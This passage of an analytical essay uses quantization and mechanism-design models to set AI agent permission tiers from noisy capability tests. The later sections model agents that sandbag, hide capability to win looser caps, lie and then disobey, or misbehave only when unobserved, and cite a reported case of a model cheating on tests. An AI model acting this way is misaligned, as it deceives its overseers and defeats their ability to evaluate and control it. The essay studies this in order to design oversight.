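Engineers face the same problem when they replace a continuous quantity with a few fixed values, as a digital recording does with loudness. They call it *quantization*. The estimates here follow a normal distribution with variance *ρ*. If *D*(*n*) is the smallest average loss that *n* values can achieve for a standard normal quantity, then the best *n* tiers give a loss of

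(1 − *ρ*) + *ρD*(*n*).

Two conditions determine the best tiers. Within a tier, the permission should be the average estimate of the agents in it, because the average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from a group. And an agent right at a cutoff should fit the tiers on either side equally well, which puts the cutoff midway between their permissions. Each condition depends on the other, and as Max (1960), in *Quantizing for minimum distortion*, pointed out, the equations need numerical methods. The usual one is the Lloyd–Max algorithm, which Flierl, in *Quantization*, sets out in four steps:

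1. Guess the permissions.
2. Put each cutoff midway between neighbouring permissions.
3. Reset each permission to the average within its new tier.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

For the standard normal distribution, the average between cutoffs *t*₁ and *t*₂ has a simple formula, which *PolarQuant* (2026), a method for compressing language models, uses for the same purpose:

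average = (φ(*t*₁) − φ(*t*₂))/(Φ(*t*₂) − Φ(*t*₁)),

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Take three tiers and start, somewhat arbitrarily, with cutoffs at −1 and 1. The average above 1 is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.53. The middle tier's average is 0 by symmetry, so the new upper cutoff is half of 1.53, or 0.76. The next rounds go as follows.

| Round | Cutoffs | Top tier's permission | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
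| 1 | ±1.00 | 1.53 | 0.262 |
| 2 | ±0.76 | 1.34 | 0.202 |
| 3 | ±0.67 | 1.27 | 0.192 |
| 4 | ±0.63 | 1.24 | 0.190 |
| Limit | ±0.61 | 1.22 | 0.190 |

Three rounds bring the loss within 1% of its minimum. To three decimals, the cutoffs settle at ±0.612 and the outer permissions at ±1.224, so 27% of agents end up in each outer tier and 46% in the middle. For a normal distribution, the answer doesn't depend on the starting guess. If agents come in clusters, the algorithm can stop short of the best arrangement, so several starting guesses are worth trying.

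Estimating first and then quantizing the estimate is a general method that *Design of Threshold-Constrained Indirect Quantizers* (Doubchak, Philosof and colleagues, 2024) traces to Wolf and Ziv. The paper warns that a tier can cover separate ranges of scores if the estimate doesn't always rise with the score. In the earlier example of leaked answers, an agent that scores 4 has an estimated capability of about 0.04. With three tiers, it would fall in the middle tier with agents that score near 0, while the top tier would cover scores from roughly 0.7 to 3.3.

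A principal may not want to announce such a rule. If she requires each tier to cover one unbroken range of scores, Doubchak and colleagues show that each cutoff should be a score at which the *estimate* is midway between the neighbouring permissions. They also give a method that searches for the best cutoffs directly, so it can't get stuck on worse ones.

### What noise does to the tiers

| Tiers | Perfect test, *D*(*n*) | *ρ* = 0.9 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
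|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.427 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.514 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.206 | 0.470 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.172 | 0.448 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

An extra tier reduces the loss by *ρ* times the drop in *D*(*n*), so it helps less when the test is noisy. Going from three tiers to five reduces the loss by 0.066 at *ρ* = 0.6 and by 0.099 at *ρ* = 0.9. A principal who can either add tiers or improve the test should usually improve the test. Two tiers at *ρ* = 0.9 give a loss of 0.427, close to the 0.400 that an unlimited number gives at *ρ* = 0.6, and three tiers at *ρ* = 0.9 do much better.

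A given number of tiers captures the same proportion of the available benefit however noisy the test is. A test of reliability *ρ* can reduce the loss by at most *ρ*, and *n* tiers achieve a fraction 1 − *D*(*n*) of that reduction, which is 64% for two tiers, 81% for three, 88% for four and 92% for five.

The cutoffs move too. On the scale of estimates, three tiers have cutoffs at ±0.612√*ρ*. Dividing by *ρ* to get back to raw scores gives

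±0.612/√*ρ*,

which is ±0.65 at *ρ* = 0.9 and ±0.79 at *ρ* = 0.6. Noise spreads the scores, and the cutoffs spread with them, so each outer tier still holds 27% of agents. The permissions move the other way, to ±1.224√*ρ*. With a reliability of 0.6, the top tier should get 0.95 instead of 1.22, because some of its members are there by luck.

Getting the permissions wrong does more damage than getting the cutoffs wrong. Suppose *ρ* = 0.6 and the principal keeps the cutoffs that suit a perfect test, ±0.612, but sets the permissions correctly for the agents in each tier. Her loss rises only from 0.514 to 0.520. If she also keeps the perfect test's permissions, her loss rises to 0.600, which is barely better than the loss with two well-designed tiers.

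### Adding a cost for each tier

Left alone, the formula always favours another tier. In practice each tier needs its own safeguards, instructions and staff who understand how it differs from the next one. Let each tier cost *q*, in the same units as the loss. The principal then wants the *n* that minimises

(1 − *ρ*) + *ρD*(*n*) + *qn*.

She should add a tier as long as *ρ*(*D*(*n*) − *D*(*n* + 1)) is more than *q*. *D* drops by 0.637 when she goes from one tier to two, and by 0.173, 0.073, 0.038 and 0.022 with each tier after that. Because the drops keep shrinking, she can stop the first time the condition fails.

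| Cost per tier | Best number at *ρ* = 0.6 | Best number at *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 7 |

The best number of tiers isn't very sensitive to the cost of each tier. For large *n*, *D*(*n*) is close to 2.7/*n*², so the best number grows with the cube root of *ρ*/*q*, and doubling it would require cutting the cost to about an eighth. Even with the better test, five levels, the number ExxonMobil uses, would make sense in this model only if each level cost less than about 3% of the loss from treating every agent alike. ExxonMobil may still have good reason to use five, because its levels also set out who is responsible for what.

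To use the table, the principal has to know *ρ*, and she often won't. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports that many benchmarks give a single run per agent without any margin of error. It proposes the intraclass correlation as a remedy, which compares the variance between subjects with the variance within them. For setting tiers, the subjects should be agents. If agents' true averages vary with variance 1 and repeated runs of the same agent vary with variance 0.67, the correlation is 1/1.67, or 0.6. This is an upper limit on the reliability of a single run, because repeated runs can't reveal an error they all share, so a principal who relies on it may set one tier too many.

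### Coarse categories in economics

Economists studying quite different settings have also found that a few coarse categories capture much of the benefit of a complete ranking. In *Coarse Matching*, McAfee starts from California's rolling blackouts, which cut off nearly all customers in turn, regardless of how much they needed the power. A complete ranking by need would be ideal but unwieldy, so McAfee asks how much of the benefit remains with two classes, high and low priority. He takes the value of serving a customer to be the customer's need times the probability of service.

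Two classes capture at least half of the improvement that a complete ranking offers over random allocation, if the cutoff is at the average. When need and service are both uniformly distributed, the share is 75%. When both are normal, it is 2/π, or 64%, the same as the share for two tiers in the running example, because in both problems the shortfall from the ideal is the variance that remains within the two classes.

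The guarantee of one half needs a condition on both distributions. If *F* is the cumulative distribution and *f* the density, *F*/*f* must rise and (1 − *F*)/*f* must fall throughout. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify, but distributions with heavier tails don't. McAfee gives a family of symmetric ones whose upper half is

*F*(*x*) = 1 − (*x* + 2^*b*)^(−1/*b*), with 0 < *b* < ½.

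As *b* approaches ½, the share that two classes capture approaches zero. At *b* = 0.4, the best single cutoff separates only the top 5% from everyone else and captures about 20%. One cutoff can separate the exceptional from the ordinary or the ordinary from the poor, but not both, and here both distinctions matter. This could apply to AI agents, depending on the scale used to measure their capabilities. METR's time horizons are far more skewed in hours than in doublings, so a principal needs more tiers if permissions should grow in proportion to hours than if they should grow by a fixed amount with each doubling.

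The case for two classes can still hold when agents know their own quality and nobody else does. *Coarse Matching with Incomplete Information* (Hoppe, Moldovanu and Ozdenoren, 2008) extends the comparison to this setting and measures the effect on total output, an intermediary's revenue and the agents' own welfare.

For more than two classes, the main result concerns how fast the loss shrinks. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Information*, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues study a seller who can offer only *n* quantities of a good to buyers who value it differently. A buyer of type *θ*, between 0 and 1, gets value *θq* from a quantity *q*, which costs *q*²/2 to produce. The efficient quantity for that buyer is *θ*, just as the ideal permission in the running example is *c*. A limited menu loses half the mean squared difference between *q* and *θ* in welfare, so the best menu satisfies the Lloyd–Max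 conditions.

If types are uniform, the best menu divides the range into *n* equal parts and loses 1/(24*n*²). For any distribution between 0 and 1, the best menu loses at most 1/(8*n*²), because it does at least as well as a menu that cuts the range into *n* intervals of width 1/*n*. The variance inside each of those intervals is at most a quarter of the squared width, or 1/(4*n*²), and the loss is half the variance. The worst-case loss therefore lies between 1/(24*n*²) and 1/(8*n*²), and doubling the number of items cuts the loss to about a quarter. Wilson had found the same rate for priority classes in 1989, and *Generalized coarse matching* (Shao, 2016) extends it to a much wider range of matching problems.

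A seller who wants to maximize revenue instead of efficiency draws the lines elsewhere. With uniform types and an unlimited menu, the seller profits most by serving the top half of buyers. With a single item, Bergemann, Shen and colleagues find that the seller should serve only the top third. The loss still shrinks at the rate 1/*n*², but the best tiers depend on whose interests the principal is serving.

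Three differences matter when we apply these results to AI agents. First, both models let the planner sort by true value, without noise, so their bounds cover only the *ρD*(*n*) part of the loss. Second, the 1/(8*n*²) bound requires a bounded range of types. The range in the running example is unbounded, though the rate is the same. Third, both models treat quality as a single number. If capability has *d* dimensions and the ideal permission depends on all of them, the loss shrinks only at the rate 1/*n*^(2/*d*). Halving the loss takes four times as many tiers with four dimensions, compared with about 1.4 times as many with one. That is a good argument for a separate short schedule in each area, like the ones in OpenAI's framework. Three areas with three tiers each give 27 combinations, but only nine tiers need rules.

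### Effort and willingness to be tested

So far, coarseness has been a drawback the principal accepts for simplicity. It can also be an advantage, because categories change how people behave. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) conclude that letter grades often motivate students better than exact marks when the students care mainly about their rank in class.

Suppose a strong student scores 80 without working and 90 with work, while a weak student scores 60 without working and 70 with work. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student comes first either way, so neither can improve their rank by working. If the teacher publishes only who reached 85, the strong student has to work to come out ahead. The weak student still has no reason to work, so where the line is drawn matters as much as whether there is one. A developer competing for a place on an AI agent leaderboard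 is in a similar position. However, the developer's extra effort may go into passing the test rather than improving real capability, which is a serious problem when developers can train a model towards the cutoff.

Coarse grades can also lead more people to apply for grading. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, model a certifier, such as a non-profit that awards an environmental label, whose only aim is to inform the public. Firms know their own quality and apply only if a better reputation is worth the cost of applying. A mediocre firm won't pay for a certificate that shows its exact quality, but it may pay for a "pass" that puts it in the same group as better firms.

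Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and applying costs 0.4, on the same scale. With exact grades, a firm of quality *x* that is just willing to apply gains *x* minus the average of the firms below it, *x*/2. That equals 0.4 at *x* = 0.8. Comparing schemes by the mean squared error of the public's estimate gives:

| What the certifier publishes | Firms that apply | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
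| Nothing | none | 0.083 |
| Exact grades | top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail, with the line at 0.5 | top 50% | 0.021 |
| "Pass" from 0.4 and exact grades from 0.8 | top 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the last scheme "honors" grading. They prove that whenever applying costs something, the most informative scheme is always either pass-fail or honors grading, never exact grading. If the certifier has to use one scale for firms with different reputations, several letter grades can be best, because a grade that would hurt a respected firm's reputation may still help an obscure one.

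The reasoning depends on certification being voluntary. Among environmental labels in OECD countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found exact grades or more than a few levels in only 5 of 174 voluntary schemes, but in all 5 mandatory ones. This fits the theory, but with so few mandatory labels it is suggestive at best. A body that invites AI developers to submit models for outside testing therefore has a reason to publish broad grades that a regulator who can compel testing lacks. The theory also assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly. It concerns only what the public learns, so a principal who has the exact score can still use it to set permissions.

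### Fixed cutoffs or tiers by rank

All the cutoffs above are fixed scores. The principal could instead put the highest-scoring 27% of agents in the top tier, the lowest-scoring 27% in the bottom tier and the rest in the middle. In the running example, the two rules place agents almost identically if many agents take the test, but they place them differently when all the scores shift together.

Scores can shift because the test changed, for example if a new version is easier than its designers intended or a new harness helps every agent. Using ranks instead of scores removes any error that affects all agents equally. But if scores shift because the agents improved, using ranks also removes information the principal wanted. Suppose there are three tiers at *ρ* = 0.6, all scores rise by 1 for either reason, and the principal doesn't notice and leaves the permissions unchanged.

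| | No shift | Test easier by 1 | Agents better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with fixed cutoffs | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Loss with tiers by rank | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.51 |

Rank-based tiers are unaffected by a test error that shifts every score equally, but they also miss any real improvement that all the agents share. If the principal sees the average score rise by 1 and can't tell why, tiers by rank have a lower expected loss than fixed cutoffs only if she is more than about 71% sure that the test is responsible. She could rarely be that sure with AI agents, whose abilities have risen with nearly every generation. Dubey and Geanakoplos find that fixed standards also motivate students better than grading on a curve, as long as the students' scores are independent of each other, which they aren't when the scores share an error.

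Ranking can also make a model's tier depend heavily on which other models were tested, because a frontier developer may have only a handful of comparable ones. A company could enter weak models to lift the rank of its best one. And the harm from a dangerous capability doesn't depend on what other agents can do. If every model in a group can write working attacks on a power grid, a rule that restricts the top 27% leaves most of them unrestricted.

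The principal can remove common errors without these problems by running a few older, well-understood agents on each new version of the test. If they score 0.5 higher than before, the test has probably become easier by about 0.5, and she can subtract that from every new agent's score. Each old agent's score has its own random error, so several agents are better than one. The method fails if the old agents' makers have since trained them on the new tasks, or if the change in the test helps only newer agents.

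### When harm jumps at a threshold

Some harm starts abruptly. An agent that is almost able to delete the right records may delete the wrong ones, and an attack that nearly works does much less damage than one that succeeds. Squared loss doesn't capture these jumps, because it treats a slightly excessive permission as only slightly harmful.

For the earlier permission with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, the best cutoff at *ρ* = 0.6 was 1.35, which earned 0.09 per agent tested. With two tiers, the Lloyd–Max method puts the cutoff at 0, and granting the permission to the upper tier loses 0.59. With three tiers, the upper cutoff is 0.79, and granting it to the top tier earns about 0.01. Three tiers designed for the wrong loss therefore do much worse than two split at 1.35. With four tiers, the top cutoff is 1.27, which by luck is close to the best cutoff and earns nearly as much, but it would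 not be as close for a different ratio of harm to benefit.

The remedy is to use the same method with a different loss. *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008) also alternates between updating the groups and updating their representatives, but it measures each grouping by the risk it adds to the eventual decision. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best grouping if the loss and the distribution meet the conditions for a unique optimum. Otherwise it may stop before reaching the best grouping, as it can with clustered agents under squared loss.

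With this kind of harm, the number of tiers depends on how many different actions the principal can take. Suppose an agent might read a database, edit it or delete from it, with harms of 1, 4 and 9 times the benefit. At *ρ* = 0.6 the cutoffs are 0, 0.89 and 1.35, which make four tiers. A fifth tier would be useless even if it added no overhead, because it wouldn't change any decision.

*Coarse Screening* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for a seller who investigates a buyer before making an offer and pays more for a more revealing investigation. The seller never needs an investigation with more possible outcomes than the number of independent decisions plus one. A seller who decides whether to sell and what to charge needs at most three outcomes, and Sun and Zhang point to automated loan systems that approve, decline or refer an application. If the price follows automatically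 from the decision to sell, two outcomes are enough.

A principal can therefore gain more by adding a useful intermediate permission than by dividing the scores more finely. Suppose she can grant the risky permission under supervision, which keeps half the benefit and cuts the harm to a tenth. If the agent is adequate with probability *p*, supervised access is worth 0.5*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), and full access is worth *p* − 9(1 − *p*). Supervised access is better than refusal once *p* exceeds 64%, and full access is better than supervised access once *p* exceeds 94%. The corresponding score cutoffs are 0.39 and 1.66 at *ρ* = 0.6, and 0.13 and 0.55 at *ρ* = 0.9.

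| Average net benefit per agent tested | *ρ* = 0.6 | *ρ* = 0.9 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or grant in full | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Refuse, supervise or grant in full | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The supervised tier adds 0.05 with the poor test, 0.03 with the better one and nothing with a perfect one. Noise made extra tiers less valuable under squared loss, but here it can make them more valuable, because supervision hedges against not knowing which side of the threshold an agent is on. This effect has a limit, because an almost uninformative test will rarely make the principal 64% sure of anything. Within that limit, a poor test is a reason to have fewer tiers when permissions vary by degree, and to add a supervised tier when the harm is abrupt.

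## Which schedules work when capability can be hidden

Every cutoff and tier so far depends on agents doing their best on the test. We now assume that an agent can perform below its capability, and does so whenever a lower score would bring better treatment. We also leave out noise to isolate the effect of hiding, so an agent that tries its best shows exactly what it can do. A strong agent can then get any treatment the principal offers a weaker one, and she must take this into account when she announces a schedule.

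### Lying, then disobeying

In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, an agent's type also includes how good its information will be once it is at work. A *verification order* ranks one type above another if the first can pass every test the second can, and so can pass for it. Typically, the higher type can do everything the lower one can and has information at least as good.

The principal and the agent interact in four steps:

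1. The principal commits to a schedule of rewards and prohibitions.
2. The agent reports a type, which can be its own or any type it can pass for.
3. The principal recommends an action for each situation the agent might meet.
4. The agent privately learns which situation it is in and acts, whether or not it follows the recommendation.

A "report" here is any behaviour the principal can take into account before she sets permissions. It might be a test score, a proposed action awaiting approval, interview answers, or a probation record. An agent can misreport without planning to. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, models that misbehave only when nobody is watching will escape retraining, even if they understand nothing about the situation.

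Because the agent acts after it reports, the schedule has to deter a combination of lying and disobeying. Suppose a coding agent can fix bugs and can also break into other systems. The principal bans break-ins only for agents that have shown they can carry them out, and she pays those agents a little extra. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Fixes bugs | Breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| Shows its full ability | 2 | banned |
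| Poses as a weak agent | 1 | 5 |

The agent gains most by lying about its capability and then disobeying. Lying gains it nothing if it then only fixes bugs, and it can't disobey if it has been honest. The remedy is to block break-ins for every agent, even one that scores low on a hacking test. The principal loses nothing by blocking a truly weak agent, which couldn't break in anyway. Bergemann and colleagues prove in general that after each report, the principal can prohibit every action she doesn't want from the reported type without changing how honest agents behave.

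### Why it is enough to look at honest schedules

The principal could combine tests, interviews and forms in more ways than anyone could search through. The *revelation principle* means she only needs to consider direct arrangements, in which each agent reports its type truthfully and follows instructions, because these can reach any outcome that a more elaborate arrangement can. To build the direct version, she works out what each type would have done in the elaborate arrangement and does it on that type's behalf. An agent gains nothing by lying about its type, because the result would be the same as copying another type's behaviour in the elaborate arrangement, which it had already chosen not to do.

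That last step works only if the verification order is *transitive*, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Suppose testers notice when an agent performs two levels below its ability, but not when it performs one level below. Then a level-3 agent can pass for level 2 and a level-2 agent can pass for level 1, but a level-3 agent can't pass for level 1. If the principal gives full access only to agents that test at level 1, level-2 agents will get it by sandbagging, but level-3 agents can't. No schedule under which all agents are honest can produce this outcome, because it would have to give full access to agents that admit to being at level 2, and level-3 agents would then claim to be at level 2. So when testers can detect only some sandbagging, the best schedule may be one under which some agents lie.

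The idea goes back to Green and Laffont (1986), who let the messages available to an agent depend on its true type. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, they identified the condition under which the revelation principle still holds, which amounts to transitivity. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggested that this condition may be too restrictive and studied arrangements in which agents need not be truthful. Bergemann and colleagues get transitivity by treating test results as certificates, which an agent can withhold but can't counterfeit.

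### What rewards can achieve

No reward can induce an agent to follow certain policies. Suppose an agent tidies a disk, and the principal wants it to delete junk and keep valuable files. The agent can tell the two apart, but the principal sees only whether it deleted something, so she can reward or penalize deletion but cannot make the reward depend on whether the file was junk.

If the agent gains 3 from deleting junk and 1 from deleting a valuable file, a penalty of 2 per deletion leaves it with a gain of 1 for junk and a loss of 1 for a valuable file, so it deletes only the junk. If the gains are reversed, no penalty per deletion works, because any penalty large enough to protect the valuable files also stops the agent from deleting junk.

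The principal can test a policy by adding up the agent's payoffs, before rewards, when it takes the intended action in each situation, and comparing that total with the total when the actions are swapped between situations. In the workable case, the intended actions give 3 + 0 = 3 and the swapped ones 0 + 1 = 1. In the hopeless case, the intended actions give 1 and the swapped ones 3. With more than two situations, the principal has to check every cycle, where each situation gets the next one's action and the last gets the first's. Rewards can make the agent follow the policy if and only if no cycle gives it a higher total than the intended actions do.

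Bergemann and colleagues impose the same requirement on reports. Suppose a principal has two equally able agents, one loyal and one disloyal, and wants to give network access only to the loyal one. If access is worth 3 to the loyal agent and 1 to the disloyal one, a charge of 2 separates them. If access is worth more to the disloyal agent, nothing can separate them, because each can imitate the other and the disloyal one will pay more.

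A circle of reports exists only if each agent in it can pass for the next. When one agent is strictly more capable than another, it can pass for the weaker one but not the reverse, so the two can't form a circle. The principal can then get the stronger agent to reveal its capability with a large enough reward, though not with permissions alone. To do this, she must know what the agent values and be able to give it as much of that as she likes.

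### A cap on what the agent may do

Bergemann and colleagues' model of sandbagging uses only permissions. For example, the agent might place orders. The right size for an order, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent learns *θ* and chooses a size *a*, and the principal loses (*a* − *θ*)². The agent would like to order *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its *bias* towards ordering too much. Its capability *c* is the largest order it can manage, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of the running example's normal scale. Bias is a known function of capability, *b*(*c*), that always lies between 0 and the smaller of *c* and ½.

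The principal sets a cap *m* on the size of orders. The agent then orders whichever is smallest of *θ* + *b*, *c* and *m*. For a cap between *b* and *c*, the principal's average payoff is

−*mb*² − (1 − *m*)³/3 + 2*b*³/3.

When the cap doesn't bind, she loses *b*² because the agent orders too much. When it does bind, she loses the square of the gap between *m* and *θ*, and large orders that would have been right fall short. Raising the cap slightly changes her payoff at the rate

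(1 − *m*)² − *b*²,

which is positive until *m* = 1 − *b*. If she knew the agent's capability, and therefore its bias, she would set the cap at 1 − *b*. An agent with *c* below 1 − *b* needs no cap, because it can't place orders that large. Her full-information cap is therefore the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*(*c*).

She doesn't know *c*, so she announces a schedule that sets a cap for each demonstrated capability. Every agent in this model prefers a looser cap and can pass for a weaker agent but not a stronger one. If the cap falls anywhere as capability rises, an agent above that point will pass for a weaker one to get a looser cap. If the cap never falls, no agent gains by hiding capability. A cap schedule is therefore incentive compatible if and only if it never falls with capability.

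### Falling, rising and mixed bias

If bias *falls* with capability, the principal does as well when agents can hide their capability as she would if she knew every agent's capability and bias, because the capability test also screens out misaligned agents. Suppose *b*(*c*) = 0.5 − 0.4*c* for capabilities between 0.5 and 1. The full-information cap equals *c* up to 0.83 and then rises more slowly, to 0.9 for the strongest agents. A weak and heavily biased agent would prefer a cap of 0.9, but it can't demonstrate the capability required to get it.

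Now suppose bias rises with capability, as *b*(*c*) = 0.4*c* − 0.1, with *c* uniform between 0.5 and 1. In the running example, *c* is 0.5 plus half the agent's percentile in the normal distribution. The full-information cap peaks at 0.786 and then falls to 0.70 for the strongest agents, whose bias is 0.3. If the principal announces this schedule, every agent above 0.786 will pretend to have a capability of 0.786, so she ends up with one common cap that differs from the one she would have chosen.

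The best common cap balances the agents for whom it is too tight against those for whom it is too loose. It satisfies

(1 − *m*)² = average of *b*(*c*)² over agents with *c* > *m*,

which here gives *m* ≈ 0.749, with both sides about 0.063. Roughly half the agents could exceed this cap.

No test result can improve on this cap, so the principal doesn't need to test agents above 0.749 to set it. She would like to loosen the cap for the less biased of these agents and tighten it for the more biased ones. But the more biased agents are also more capable, and an incentive-compatible schedule can only vary the cap by making it looser for more capable agents. Weaker agents don't need a test either, because their own limits keep them below the cap.

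How much hiding adds to her loss depends on how steeply bias rises with capability. In a harsher example, half the agents can manage orders up to 0.9 and have no bias, while the other half can manage any order and have a bias of 0.5. The table compares her average loss in the two examples.

| Policy | *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1 | Harsher example |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0396 | 0.0835 |
| Full-information schedule, agents hide | 0.0372 | 0.0712 |
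| Best common cap | 0.0371 | 0.0539 |
| Full-information schedule, agents can't hide | 0.0370 | 0.0418 |

In the mild example, the best common cap gets 97% of the improvement possible with full information, and even the naive schedule gets 90%. In the harsher example, the best common cap (now 0.646) gets 71% and the naive schedule only 30%. A principal who worries about strong, badly misaligned agents therefore loses a lot by announcing a schedule those agents can evade. Caps in general are also limited. In the mild example, a cap removes less than a tenth of the loss even with full information, because many orders are slightly too large but still below the cap.

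When bias rises over some range and falls over another, the best schedule combines both solutions through *ironing*, a procedure that flattens the stretches that slope the wrong way. Let *z* = (1 − *m*)², where *m* is the cap, so *z* falls as the cap rises with capability. The ideal *z* for an agent with a binding cap is *b*². Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal should fit a falling curve to *b*² by least squares, keeping *z* at or above (1 − *c*)². The curve can follow *b*² where it already falls, but must stay flat wherever *b*² rises and for some distance on either side. The cap is then 1 − √*z*.

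In one of their examples, the bias is 0.08 for the weakest and strongest agents and peaks at 0.48 halfway between them. As capability increases, the full-information cap rises to 0.62, drops to 0.52 and then climbs to 0.92. With *c* uniform between 0.5 and 1, the ironed schedule gives every agent with a capability between 0.57 and 0.84 a cap of 0.57, and above that range the cap rises to 0.92. The strongest agents get more freedom because they can prove they are strong, and in this example agents that strong are well aligned.

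### Tiers that come from incentives

The flat stretches are tiers, since they give agents of different capability the same permission. They arise even though the test is perfect and there is no penalty for adding tiers. In the earlier quantization problem, the principal could always reduce her loss by adding a tier, but splitting one of these tiers would not help her, because the stronger agents in it would pass for whichever group got the looser cap.

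Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, show how many such tiers a principal can need. In their model, the agent privately knows which options are feasible and can reveal all or only some of them. The principal can check and use only the options the agent reveals. A more capable agent has every option a less capable one has, and more. The principal commits in advance to what she will do with each set of revealed options, which determines how well off each agent will be.

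The agent reveals everything if and only if two conditions hold: revealing more never leaves it worse off, and revealing nothing new gets it at least the worst outcome the principal can impose with the options she already has. Gan and Li plot the payoff each agent would get if the principal knew its options, which they call the complete-information curve. Under the best policy, the agent's payoff either follows this curve or stays constant, and there are at most as many constant stretches as downward-sloping stretches of the curve.

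This is because the principal loses more the further she moves an agent's payoff from the curve. She can follow the curve where it rises, but following it where it falls would give agents a reason to hide capability, so she loses least by keeping the payoff level across the fall. For any policy without this shape, some policy with it does at least as well for every mix of agents and strictly better for some mixes. Where to put the level stretches still depends on the mix.

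In one application, a firm wants a product approved and an authority wants to approve only good products. Suppose 30% of products are good. The firm's best available test is between 50% and 100% accurate, and the firm can always run a worse one. An authority that knew the firm's best test would approve nothing if that test was less than 70% accurate. If the test was just above 70% accurate, the authority would approve every product that passed, which is about 42% of products. If the test was perfect, it would approve only the 30% that are good, so a firm with a perfect test has a reason to run one that is just above 70% accurate instead.

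Under the best policy, the authority promises the same approval rate to every firm whose test can reach 70% accuracy. If firms' best accuracies are spread evenly, that rate is about 33%. A firm with a perfect test gets approval for all its good products and a few bad ones. A firm with a 70% test gets approval for about four in five of the products that pass. The two firms do equally well, but the authority learns much more from the first. Similarly, agents in such a tier are equally well off, though the principal may use them differently.

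Gan and Li assume that everyone knows what each revealed option is worth to both sides, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' principal can't see an agent's bias directly. The counting argument still applies to caps, because the principal's loss again grows with distance from the ideal cap and the schedule again mustn't fall. The principal needs at most one shared cap for each stretch over which the full-information cap falls.

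A principal who has already chosen a few tiers for simplicity should likewise merge any two neighbouring tiers if the one for stronger agents would be stricter, and then reset the permission for the merged group. In a falling schedule, where stronger models get less permission, as in the frontier-safety policies, this applies to every pair of neighbours. She would therefore end up with a single tier if models want access and can hide their capabilities.

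### How much depends on the assumptions

The models assume *exact certification*, meaning that a strong agent can always prove its full strength, can imitate any weaker agent perfectly, and never gets an unlucky score. With a noisy test, agents can't choose their exact result, which changes their incentive to hide capabilities. The verification order can also change as testers get better at bringing out hidden skills, and it may leave many agents unranked relative to each other. For example, an agent that is good at chemistry and one that is good at hacking can't imitate each other, so the principal can treat them differently without giving either a reason to lie.

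The *known link* between capability and bias looks like the least realistic assumption, but part of it is easy to relax. Suppose agents of equal capability differ in bias, and the principal knows only the distribution of their biases. They all want looser caps, so a menu of caps can't separate them. She can still use the same formulas if she replaces *b*(*c*)² with the average of *b*² at each capability. The spread then acts like extra bias. For example, if agents of some capability have an average bias of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of *b*² is 0.0625 and their full-information cap is 0.75, compared with 0.80 if they all had a bias of exactly 0.2.

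She needs to know whether bias rises or falls. If she believes that it falls as 0.5 − 0.4*c* when it really rises as 0.4*c* − 0.1, she lets the strongest agents place orders up to 0.9 and gets less than half of the improvement that full information would allow. The opposite mistake is worse. If she sets a common cap of 0.749 when bias really falls, she ends up worse off than with no cap at all, because the cap holds back agents she could have trusted.

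Bergemann and colleagues take no position on which case describes AI. They mention that more capable systems might converge to human values, but also that powerful models might be more misaligned. METR's finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol points towards the second possibility, but one model is weak evidence for a trend, and cheating on tests may not predict how a model behaves at work.

Bergemann and colleagues note that more complicated permissions than caps, such as a ban on a middle range of actions, can sometimes do slightly better, though caps came close to the best in their simulations. Rewards would make a much larger difference. In the mild example, the strongest agent's own average loss is 0.072 under its full-information cap of 0.70 and 0.045 under the looser cap it could get by hiding its capability. A bonus for demonstrated capability, rising to at least the 0.027 difference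 for the strongest agents, can make the full-information schedule incentive compatible, and weaker agents couldn't claim it. This helps only if the developer can deliver something that the agent values more than access.

*Commitment* is the hardest assumption to meet in practice. Under the common cap of 0.749, a principal who learns that an agent has a capability of 1 will want to tighten its cap to 0.70. If agents expect this, they will hide their capabilities. With a single common cap, she can avoid the temptation by not testing beyond the cap. In the mixed case she can't avoid it, because she must test the strong agents to free the strongest. Gan and Li's principal faces a similar temptation to exploit whatever the agent reveals, and she has to resist it wherever the agent's payoff is constant.

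Finally, the results do not guarantee that agents will be honest. Each schedule makes honesty one of the agent's best choices, but an agent that is indifferent between honesty and another choice might not choose honesty, and several agents might coordinate on a different outcome.

### When the principal can't list the agent's actions

All these models assume that the principal knows every action an agent might take and is unsure only which of them a particular agent can take. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but not what others exist. She pays the agent according to its output, and neither the output nor the payment can be negative. She judges each contract by its worst case.

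Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is one third, and one of the known actions would leave the agent with 400. The agent will take an unknown action only if it expects at least 400 from doing so. The principal keeps twice as much as she pays the agent, so she can expect at least 800.

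If the known action produces an average output *Y* at a cost *x* to the agent, a share *α* guarantees the principal

(1 − *α*)*Y* − *x*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

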